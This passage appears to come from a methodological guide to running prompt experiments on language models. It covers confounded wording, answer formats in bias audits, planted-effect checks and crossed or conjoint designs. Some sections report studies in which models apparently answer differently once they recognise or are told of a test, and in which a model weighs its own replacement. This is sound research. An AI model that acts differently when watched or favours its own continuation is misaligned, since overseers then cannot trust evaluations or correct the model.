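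Their formal argument is that the two questions have different correct answers, but a researcher who doesn't say which one is meant sends the same prompt for both. Any model, however good, answers that prompt in one way, so if it is right about one question, it is wrong about the other.

The proof holds for any ambiguous prompt, but it doesn't show which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia argue that models learn mostly from descriptions of the world as it is, where expensive products tend to have expensive rivals, so a model is likely to answer the question about observed prices. The rival prices that GPT-4o mini filled in support this view.

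### The same problem in surveys of people

Political scientists had already described this problem in human respondents. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs about its background. If Z is the version someone reads and B is their background beliefs, the condition is:

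B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Assigning the versions at random doesn't guarantee this, because people form these beliefs after reading.

In 2015, Dafoe and colleagues had 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The basic scenario said either that the country was a democracy or that it was not. Readers then answered ten questions about the country's background, such as its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that readers would not treat the answers as results of its current government. All ten answers differed significantly between the two versions, in the direction expected from real countries. For example, readers thought the democracy was richer and more likely to be mainly Christian. Telling readers that the scenario was general, and not about a specific country,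 did little to reduce these differences.

A human respondent is at least the same person whichever version they read, but when a model plays a customer, a change in wording can change the customer's implied history as well as the shop.

### Stating the missing facts

One remedy is to state the facts that the model might otherwise fill in. Gui and Toubia described 500 invented customers for each product, giving details such as age, income and household size. This brought the model's purchases closer to people's but didn't remove the problem.

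For Coca-Cola, they also stated that a rival brand cost $8.26, the usual price of Coca-Cola. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Many real shoppers prefer one brand or don't check the rival's price, so their purchases would fall more gradually as the price rose. Stating the rival's price stopped the model from guessing it, but also made that price dominate the decision. Consumer researchers call such excessive attention to one factor "focalism".

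More detail can also make predictions worse. In another test, Gui and Toubia added the traits of real survey participants to the prompt in 12 stages. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual share of buyers, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Traits stated | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and political details | 14 | 0.225 |
| The same, plus a score for how freely the person spends | 15 | 0.097 |
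| The same, plus nine more measures, such as attitude to risk | 24 or 25, depending on the count | 0.203 |
| The same, plus five personality scores | 30 | 0.193 |

Gui and Toubia count 25 traits in the third row because one of the nine additions, a measure of impatience, consists of two scores. The spending score accounted for most of the improvement, which they could tell only because they had human answers to compare with. They added the traits in only one order, so the later increase might come from particular traits or from the list getting longer.

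The choice of details also mattered in the other two studies. In the survey test by Lin and colleagues, stating region, income, education and marital status at first increased the differences between versions in several models. Details about religion and the survey's topic reduced them. When Dafoe and colleagues stated a country's alliances, trade and military strength, beliefs about these and closely related facts differed less, but beliefs about the country's region, wealth and religion still differed widely.

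Dafoe and colleagues also warn that a stated fact can strengthen other inferences. If the scenario places the country in the Middle East, a reader can infer more about its likely religion from the word "democracy" than if the country could be anywhere.

### Making the change random

The researcher can give the model a reason not to infer anything from the change, instead of stating every fact. Gui and Toubia told the model that a survey had drawn the price at random from a given range and that each customer saw only one price. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. The error also fell in every other OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to over 60%.

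GPT-4o mini started with an average error of 53 points. That is worse than always predicting that 50% of customers would buy, whatever the product and price, which can never be wrong by more than 50 points.

Besides adding a statement about randomness, the new prompt told the model that it was an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, whereas the original told it that it was a customer. It also gave the range of prices, which could help the model work out which prices were normal. Either of these changes might have reduced the error. A cleaner test would use the expert role and the price range in both prompts and add the statement about randomness to only one.

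The new prompt still did better after Gui and Toubia fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o mini on the human answers. On new types of product, the model's error was 0.134 with the original prompt in both training and testing, and 0.113 with the new one. When they added Amazon purchase records to the training data, the errors rose to 0.233 and 0.120. But the Amazon records used the original "customer" prompt, so the new prompt also helped the model tell the two sources apart, which any distinctive label might have done.

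Dafoe and colleagues put the randomness inside the story. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president dies and the military takes over, or the president lives and the democracy survives. With this version, readers' background beliefs differed least between the two outcomes, because chance decided the country's form of government. Unlike Gui and Toubia's prompt, a story like this doesn't reveal that the reader is in an experiment. Revealing that might itself change a model's choices.

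This method has its own problems. The result applies only to fragile democracies, and readers might sympathise with a president who survived a shooting. To check for sympathy, Dafoe and colleagues wrote another version in which killing a dictator led to democracy, and the effect of democracy was similar. The story also has to state the odds of each outcome. In a study of workplace childcare, employees in the story won or lost a place by lottery, but readers' beliefs about the company still differed between the two versions, perhaps because they assumed the company offered more places when the employee won.

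Setting a factor at random removes only the model's inferences about what usually accompanies it, so the factor's consequences remain. In the investment question, a coin toss could decide whether an adviser manages a client's $10,000 or the adviser's own. The model would then have no reason to assume that the adviser with the client's money is more experienced. That adviser would still have legal duties to the client, because those duties come with managing a client's money.

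### Do the model's inferences belong to the effect?

A good objection to applying all this to preference tests is that they study the model's own choices. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict what people would do, so an invented rival price was a mistake. In a preference test, if "a client's money" makes a model assume the client is elderly and avoid the gamble, the phrase did change its choice. Lin's review of psychological research likewise separates describing what a model does under given prompts from simulating people, which also requires a match with human data.

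The objection also explains a disagreement about random assignment. *The Illusion of Intervention* argues that experiments on simulated people are really observational studies, while *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats them as randomized by construction. The text is randomly assigned, because the researcher decides which version the model reads. But the model fills in the missing facts only after reading that version, so those facts depend on the edit.

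Whether those consequences belong in the result depends on the claim. An ordinary shift measures the total effect of a wording, which includes everything the edit leads the model to infer. "This phrase makes the model gamble less" is a claim about that total effect. "The model is more careful with other people's money" is a claim about the attribute effect, which is what remains when the inferred facts are held fixed. It could be false if the model gambles less only because it imagines that the client is elderly.

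### A name and a neighbourhood

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans:

> Emily Walsh has applied for a $10,000 loan to renovate her kitchen. She earns $52,000 a year and has no debts. Approve or decline?

The second version changes the name to Lakisha Washington. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) warns that the extra signals a name carries can break information equivalence. The model might guess the applicant's neighbourhood from her name, and the neighbourhood suggests how much her home is worth.

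The researcher runs both versions as written, then runs them again with the neighbourhood stated. In separate sessions, the researcher asks the model to guess the neighbourhood from the original text. The rates below are invented.

| | Emily Walsh | Lakisha Washington | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, no neighbourhood stated | 74% | 62% | −12 points |
| Approved, wealthier neighbourhood stated | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
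| Approved, poorer neighbourhood stated | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Model guesses the wealthier neighbourhood | 70% | 20% | −50 points |

The total effect of the name is −12 points. With the neighbourhood fixed, the effect is −2 points, so the guessed neighbourhood could explain the other 10. The guesses and the stated-neighbourhood rates together predict the approval rates in the first row:

Emily: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 60% = 74%

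Lakisha: 0.20 × 78% + 0.80 × 58% = 62%

A real test may not match so neatly. If the approval rates without a neighbourhood were 70% and 69%, the model would be guessing different neighbourhoods when asked but making little use of them in its decisions, much as most models did with Chilean surnames. Alternatively, stating the neighbourhood may have given it too much weight, as happened with the rival price in the Coca-Cola test.

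The guesses need a noise floor too. Lin and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of answers by adding up the absolute differences in each answer's share and halving the total. For the guesses in the table, this gives (0.50 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.50. With 30 runs of each version and a true share of 50% in both, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10.

The attribute effect may also depend on the neighbourhood in the prompt. Suppose the model approved Emily and Lakisha 80% of the time each in the wealthier neighbourhood, but approved Emily 60% of the time and Lakisha 48% in the poorer one. The effect of the name would then be zero in the wealthier neighbourhood and −12 points in the poorer one. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one part of a text as its average over all possible variations of the rest. A researcher who reports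 such an average has to say which neighbourhoods it covers and how much weight each one gets.

Even when the neighbourhood is fixed, the model can still infer other things from the name, such as education. Dafoe and colleagues saw readers do this in a study of welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding a rating of the applicant as a worker reduced most differences in background beliefs, but the name still affected whether readers thought she grew up poor and whether they thought she would soon have another child.

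Telling the model that names were assigned at random helps little. If the prompt said that the bank had replaced every applicant's name with a random one to protect privacy, the name would stop being evidence of an applicant's race as well as her neighbourhood.

| Question | Effect to measure |
|---|---|
| Will this system treat applicants with different names differently? | Total effect, using the prompts that the system will receive |
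| Does the model treat applicants differently when their circumstances are the same? | Attribute effect, with the relevant circumstances stated |
| Is the model more careful with other people's money? | Attribute effect, with facts such as the client's age stated |
| How would real people respond to a higher price? | Effect of the price with other facts fixed, checked against human data |

The 12-point gap is the relevant figure for a bank whose application form omits the address, and the 2-point gap is the relevant one if the form always includes it. The other 10 points come from an assumption about the neighbourhood, but that doesn't excuse the larger gap, because the model inferred the neighbourhood from the applicant's name.

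## Can the test itself create or hide an effect?

Yes, the answer format, meaning the kind of reply required, can change the apparent effect of a factor. A model may score two applicants equally when it sees them separately, favour one when it has to choose, and call them equal again when the prompt allows a tie. Showing near-identical options side by side is also a problem because it reveals exactly what the researcher changed. A model that reads only the "client's money" version of the investment question has no sign that another version exists.

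### A bias that changed direction

Audits disagree about whether language models favour or penalise minorities. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that answer formats explain much of the disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, then made eight versions of each, 600 in all, using names that suggested men and women of four racial groups. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, and divided $10,000 among several.

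In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions below, a gap that chance could explain, and Black claimants ranked about the same as white claimants. Only Asian claimants went from a clear advantage in the ratings to a clear penalty in the rankings, and both effects are very small.

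A model saw one appeal when rating and several when ranking, so the two tasks differ in more than the type of answer. Asking for a separate rating of each appeal in a group would help to distinguish these explanations. But the reply would then be a list instead of one number, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* warns that this could encourage a model to spread its ratings out.

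When models divided the money, the result depended on how obvious the comparison was:

| Appeals shown together | Equal splits, median model | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same appeal, names from different racial groups | 100% | $36 |
| Same appeal, male and female names | 100% | $25 |
| Different appeals, names from different racial groups | 2% | $121 |
| Different appeals, male and female names | 28% | $102 |

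Lukk concludes that obvious comparisons understate bias, but the gaps are absolute, so chance alone makes them larger than zero. Chance adds little to them when a model splits the money equally and much more when the amounts vary with the story. A placebo set, with different appeals but names from only one group, would show how much of the $121 is noise.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise a test and give the socially desirable answer, they may have learned how to respond to prompts that resemble bias tests, or they may be treating equal needs equally, as they should. Lukk thinks the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals differed in the cause of the need. But the cause can be a reason to give someone more or less, so a better comparison would use a detail that is as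 irrelevant as a name, such as a hobby.

### The same test in hiring, lending and medicine

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made that comparison while testing whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi K3. They took 12 applications in each field from *AgentFairBench* and presented each one under the 40 names Lukk had used.

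The models rated single applications from 1 to 5 or gave a yes/no decision, such as whether to invite the applicant to an interview. They also ranked sets of four, with equal ranks allowed. The ranking sets came in four kinds:

| | One application shown four times | Four applications of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Names from four racial groups** | An obvious comparison of race | A disguised comparison of race |
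| **Names from one group** | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | A placebo with no comparison of race or gender |

In the disguised sets, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position. Averaging over many sets therefore cancels the effects of quality and position, even though no single prompt looks like a comparison of races.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The table gives the hiring results for Black applicants compared with white ones.

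| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes/no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The rating advantage is about half the size of Lukk's. In lending, the advantage was similar, at +0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. Its p-value is about 0.0025, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014 to remain significant by itself after the correction. A small rating advantage for Black applicants therefore remains plausible.

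The order of the list also mattered. In the disguised sets, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that position matters more than race or gender.

### Planting a difference

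A null result means little if the method could not have found an effect. To check, a researcher can plant a difference of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the disguised triage rankings:

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
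| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger differences but not the two smaller ones, and the ranking penalty Lukk reported was only 0.067 positions. Planting differences in the rankings also tests only the analysis, not whether the prompts would bring out a model's bias.

To check whether a test can detect an effect, the researcher needs to include a change that ought to affect the choice. In Lukk's appeals, people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it, so the task could clearly elicit unequal treatment. In the investment question, the researcher could add that the client has asked for safe investments. If the model still chooses the risky option just as often, the test may be too insensitive to detect a subtler factor.

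Vohra and Ravikiran set tighter limits using equivalence tests. In hiring, they ruled out a rating difference as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. Their first ranking sample was too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions, so they added 3,000 requests after seeing the result, and disclosed this. The combined estimate for Black applicants was +0.008 positions, with a 90% interval that stayed within 0.052 positions of zero.

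This rules out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but only for Black applicants, whereas Lukk found the penalty for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only ranking differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could easily have missed a penalty like Lukk's.

The study is also limited to five models and 12 applications per field. It used names as the only cue and didn't check what the models inferred from them. Four of the five models ran without reasoning. Its rankings allowed ties and Lukk's didn't, so part of the reversal may depend on forcing models to choose.

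When the same five models judged Lukk's original appeals, both effects had the same direction as before. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than white claimants, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher. But both intervals included zero, so this is weak evidence that the reversal depends on something in the charity appeals.

### What a tie shows

The models tied every set made from a single application, whether the four copies differed in race or in a hobby or neighbourhood. They never tied sets whose applications differed in quality. Equal treatment was therefore not limited to race and gender, as Lukk had suggested.

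The ties don't show whether the models had a racial preference. The prompt allowed equal ranks for applications that deserved equal priority, as four copies of one application do. An unbiased model would tie them, but so would a biased model that recognised the test and hid its preference.

Forbidding ties can make models choose by position. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open-weight models compare résumés that differed in their activities and interests section. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the models judged at least 94% of pairs to be ties. When it forbade them, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first.

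In forced comparisons with Anglo-Australian candidates, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, well below the four-fifths threshold. Chen and Xiao call this result spurious because the gap disappeared when ties were allowed, but a weak preference would also disappear. If they ran these pairs in both orders, as they did in their other comparisons, a constant preference for the first candidate would have cancelled out. In that case, something in the text probably contributed, perhaps ethnicity or the particular activities described. The models also ran at temperature zero, which can exaggerate a slight preference.

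In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion and recommend forced comparisons to expose hidden bias. They converted existing bias tests into two forms. In one, the model answers separate prompts about whether a school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James. In the other, the model chooses which of the two the school should hire. On one test about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender gap in separate questions but chose the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to pick. The effect varied widely, and two of the ten main models showed almost no gap in either form. When the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer, the two forms gave similar results.

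Separate questions and a forced choice measure different things, so separate questions can hide a slight preference that a forced choice makes look strong. A model that rates Mary very slightly above James could answer "yes" to both separate questions and still choose Mary every time it has to pick one.

To measure how strongly the model prefers another candidate over James, the researcher can give James one month of extra experience, then six months, then two years. If one month makes the model switch to James, the preference was little more than a tiebreaker. If two years don't, the preference could disadvantage James even when he is clearly better qualified. For a company's audit, the most relevant test format is the one its software will use.

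### Checking that the groups saw the same cases

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported an effect that their schedule had created. They reran part of the hiring test with two new versions of the instructions to see whether the wording mattered. With the first version, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants.

The cause was how they had matched names to applications. The schedule in effect cycled through 12 applications and 40 names in step. Both numbers are divisible by four, so each application was paired with only every fourth name, and the racial groups ended up with different applications. The table compares the average ratings with the gap that the choice of applications alone would produce, based on the main test, which paired every application with every name.

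| Instructions | Black names | White names | Gap | Gap due to the applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New wording, faulty schedule | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| New wording, balanced schedule | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0 |

Differences between the applications account for almost the entire gap in the second row. Comparing the groups on the same applications reduced the apparent effect from −0.32 to −0.01.

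A composition check catches this mistake. Before the runs, the researcher counts how often each level of the factor appears with each scenario, wording and option order, and checks that the counts match across levels. The researcher then repeats the count on the valid answers, because refusals can unbalance the schedule. A file comparison would not have caught the mistake, since each prompt was correct.

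### Asking a model what a request was for

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the models recognised the audit by showing each one, in a new session, some requests it had received earlier and asking what they were for. One version of the question offered five options, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and the other was open-ended. The table gives the share of requests that the models called a fairness test.

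| Request | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| One application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| Single application | 50% | 0% |

The models chose "fairness test" in the multiple-choice question even more often for the placebo sets, which contained no comparison of race or gender. Offering that option probably suggested the idea, so these answers don't show that the disguise failed. The 2% from the free answers may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the sorting of those answers relied on a simple, unvalidated keyword search.

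Both questions also came after the decision, so they measure what a model concludes about a request when asked, not whether it considered the purpose while ranking the applicants. Because the models recognised all the sets of identical applications equally often, the study can't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of identical content.

### Does recognising a test change the choice?

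The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) in which models were told they were in a test. The models estimated quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Swapping the two sides shifted most models' estimates towards the good cause, although the prompt asked for the most accurate answer.

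The researchers then reran some models with an opening sentence stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. The bias fell in almost all of them. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Telling a model that it is being tested can therefore hide an effect. But being told about a test is different from noticing one, and the sentence disclosing the test may also have worked as a hint to be careful. A placebo such as "This prompt is part of a collection of estimation questions" would show how much any opening sentence changes the estimates.

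With the original prompts, most models rarely mentioned a test in their reasoning. In the few models that mentioned one often enough to compare, answers were less biased when the reasoning mentioned a test. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the runs in which a model mentions a test may differ in other ways. Published summaries of a model's reasoning can also omit these mentions. For Claude Opus 4.8, Betley and colleagues found clear mentions in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts and 2.6% of the summaries.

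A prompt's resemblance to a test may be enough to change a model's answer. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied which pronouns six older open models used for a person with a given physical trait, such as a moustache. Prompts that mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions, as bias tests often do, made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. However, asking for "the gendered pronoun that comes to mind" instead of "the word that comes to mind" also changes the question, so the models may have been responding to the new request rather than to the resemblance to a test.

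Models sometimes write about being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide whether a new AI system should replace the current one, telling them in some cases that they were the current system and in others that they were the new one. One model wrote "Maybe the test is a trick" in its reasoning and considered that the current system might be biased towards staying. This suggests that such tests could underestimate a bias, but it doesn't show what the model would have chosen if it hadn't been suspicious.

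## When should several factors be varied together?

Researchers should vary several factors together when the effect of one might depend on another, or when they want to estimate many effects from a limited number of runs. When they change only one factor, the shift they measure holds only for prompts in which everything else stays the same.

Suppose we add a sentence to the investment question saying whether the choice will stay private or become public. The table gives invented rates of choosing the certain $400.

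| | Choice stays private | Choice becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| **Your own money** | 50% | 50% |
| **A client's money** | 50% | 62% |

A researcher who starts with the private choice about "your own money" and changes one factor at a time will run three of these four versions. All three give 50%, so neither factor seems to matter, and adding more runs won't change that.

### Calculating an interaction

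An interaction is a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. With two factors, it is the difference between two shifts:

(62% − 50%) − (50% − 50%) = 12 points

The first bracket is the effect of the client's money when the choice is public, and the second is its effect when the choice is private. Starting with the effect of publicity instead gives the same 12 points.

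The main effect is the average of the two shifts, (12 + 0) / 2 = 6 points. It doesn't match the shift in either column of the table, so a report should give both shifts whenever the interaction is large.

Some sources would halve this 12-point interaction and report it as 6 points. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces that convention to the statistician Frank Yates, who halved the difference so that interactions and main effects would have the same standard error. Without the halving, the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Detecting the 12-point interaction with 80% power takes about 2,150 runs across the four versions, roughly four times as many as it takes to detect a 12-point shift between two versions.

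Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If a factor doubles the odds of choosing an option, a rate of 50% becomes 67%, but a rate of 90% becomes only 95%. The two shifts differ by 12 percentage points, although the odds doubled both times. When choice rates are close to 0% or 100%, the researcher should check whether the interaction remains on the odds scale.

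### Fisher's case for crossed designs

A crossed design runs every combination of the factors' levels. The four-version tests of Peter and Kate and of Alex and "you" were small examples. The method comes from agricultural research, where Ronald Fisher promoted it in the early twentieth century. Walwyn and colleagues list four benefits that he claimed for it:

- It reveals interactions, on which a series of single-factor experiments sheds no light.
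- It estimates each factor's effect more precisely for the same number of observations.
- Its conclusions have what Fisher called "a very much wider inductive basis", because they hold across varied conditions.
- It has room for extra factors of secondary interest.

Varying factors together gives more precise estimates because each run helps estimate the effect of every factor. With four factors at two levels each and a budget of 800 runs, a one-at-a-time plan needs five versions (the baseline and one for each change), while a crossed plan needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

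| | One at a time | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of each version | 160 | 50 |
| Runs compared for each factor | 160 with 160 | 400 with 400 |
| Standard error of each effect, near 50% | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 15.7 points | 9.9 points |

In the crossed plan, each level of each factor appears in half of the runs, so all 800 runs help estimate all four effects. The one-at-a-time plan would need 2,000 runs to match that precision. Giving its baseline twice as many runs as each of the other versions lowers the standard error only from 5.6 to 5.3 points.

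However, the crossed plan estimates an average effect over eight backgrounds, while the other plan estimates the effect in one. For any single background, the crossed plan compares only 50 runs with 50. It would also detect a 12-point interaction between two of the factors only about 40% of the time.

Medical researchers have used crossed designs for a different purpose, which is to measure what each treatment does alone. In 1978, Richard Peto argued that testing two treatments in one trial gives "two independent answers for the price of one". A trial with 17,187 patients who had suspected heart attacks tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug this way. It used all the patients to estimate each drug's effect, on the assumption that the drugs did not interact. Applied to the table above, that method would give an estimate that the client's money raises the rate by 6 points when the choice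 is private, although the true effect there is zero.

### What single-factor pairs do better

A single-factor pair is easier to write, check and explain. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe a survey that asked whether the United States should admit more low-skilled immigrants or, in another version, more high-skilled immigrants. Only the words "low" and "high" differed between the versions, so any difference in the answers came from those words.

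A crossed design contains many pairs of versions that differ in only one factor. Four two-level factors give 16 versions and 32 such pairs, while ten give 1,024 versions and 5,120 pairs. A template can keep the wording consistent, but someone still has to check that each combination makes sense. For example, "a client's money" and "you will keep the profit" are each clear alone, but together they describe a strange arrangement that might be theft.

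Some combinations are impossible. In a survey about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists with no formal education and gave doctors at least two years of college. With such exclusions, a simple comparison of doctors with janitors also reflects education, because every doctor is educated and some janitors are not. The researcher has to compare the two jobs within each level of education and then average the results.

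### Running only some of the combinations

A fractional design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. Walwyn and colleagues describe an experiment on six changes to the feedback that hospitals receive about their performance. It assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 combinations.

The saving has a price called aliasing, which means that the design can't tell certain effects apart. Suppose the investment lasts either one year or ten, and that this makes no difference to the model. A half-size design might run these four of the eight combinations:

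| Money | Choice | Term | Certain $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Private | One year | 50% |
| Client's | Private | Ten years | 50% |
| Own | Public | Ten years | 50% |
| Client's | Public | One year | 62% |

The one-year versions average 56% and the ten-year versions 50%, so the term appears to have a 6-point effect, but the whole difference comes from the interaction between the client's money and publicity. With more factors, the researcher can choose combinations that mix main effects only with interactions among many factors, which are usually small. Assuming those interactions were small, researchers could estimate all the main effects and two-way interactions in the hospital experiment, but they could not separate some three-way interactions from others.

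### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis draws the level of every factor at random for each question. Marketing researchers have used it since the early 1970s to find out which product features matter to customers, and Hainmueller and colleagues adapted it for political science.

In July 2012, they showed Americans pairs of fictional presidential candidates who varied in eight attributes, such as religion, profession, income and age. The attributes allowed 186,624 different candidates, but 311 people rated only 3,466. Almost no candidate appeared more than once or twice, so comparing two particular candidates was hopeless. The researchers instead estimated each attribute's average marginal component effect. For income, the idea has three steps:

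1. Find the probability that people choose a rich candidate over a given opponent, and the probability for a poor candidate who is otherwise identical. Take the difference.
2. Do the same for every other combination of the remaining attributes.
3. Average the differences, weighting each combination by how often it occurs.

These steps are unnecessary when the attributes vary independently. The effect is then the choice rate for all profiles with one level of an attribute minus the rate for all profiles with the other level (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026).

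The average effect depends on the weights. In the investment example, the average effect of the client's money is 1.2 points if a tenth of the prompts make the choice public, 6 points if half do, and 10.8 points if nine-tenths do. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could choose weights that exaggerate an effect, and recommend weighting every combination equally unless there is a good reason not to. In a company's audit, matching how often each combination occurs in real applications would be a good reason.

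An average effect near zero also doesn't show that a factor never matters, because opposite effects at different settings of the other factors can cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to the conclusion, based on average effects, that a candidate's race had little influence.

Researchers can look for interactions by splitting the data. In the immigration survey, being a doctor instead of a janitor raised an immigrant's chance of selection by 22 percentage points if the person had no plans to work, but by 7 points if they already had a job contract. Each figure has a standard error of 6 points. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

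Conjoint analysis works well with language models because researchers can ask each question in a separate session, so earlier profiles can't affect later answers. Varying many details at once also makes it less obvious which one the researcher cares about.

### What a model would pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study models as travel assistants. They combined seven attributes to create 480 hotel room descriptions, then paired these at random to make 240 choices. Each model chose a room on behalf of a user, at temperature zero.

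The researchers then estimated how strongly each attribute affected the choices. They divided each estimate by the effect of one extra Hong Kong dollar to get the model's willingness to pay, which is the price increase that would cancel out the attribute's appeal. The last column comes from an earlier survey of people.

| HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
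| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models valued the club far more than people did, and its description was the longest. Removing the phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails cut the club's value by roughly half in all three models. Reusens and colleagues see this as a way to manipulate travel assistants. But removing the phrase also removes benefits, and a club with free breakfast is worth more than one with no stated benefits. Testing a longer description that adds no benefits would show how much of the effect comes from length.

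Some of the figures are unstable. Swapping the two rooms in every question changed GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so the most a model could give up for anything was HK$1,600. Llama's values for the club and the refundable booking exceed that limit, so they are extrapolations.

The background mattered even more. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and no other attribute had a measurable value. When a company was paying, the estimated value of the club reached HK$92,562 a night, because the estimate is divided by the effect of price, which was then close to zero. These are interactions between the user's description and the room's attributes.

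The study could not detect interactions among the attributes themselves, because its statistical model assumed that the club was worth the same whatever the view or the floor. Varying factors together lets researchers look for interactions, but only if the analysis includes them.

### A hiring bias that appeared with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how a result found with simple prompts can fail when the prompts include more context. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated differences in how it treated applicants with different names. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short prompts, then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, while keeping an instruction against bias in every prompt.

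The gaps returned, in favour of Black and female applicants. Adding details about Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

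So the effect of the applicant's race depended on at least three other features of the prompt. The study doesn't fully separate them, because Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, location and culture together. When they deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, the gap stayed about the same size, which rules out those phrases as the explanation. Testing every combination of the three details and the applicant's race would take 16 versions of each prompt and show which detail matters.

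The evidence on selective hiring is weaker for Claude because the model changed along with the instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule, which would have hidden any gap, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

### Preferences in a news article and on Reddit

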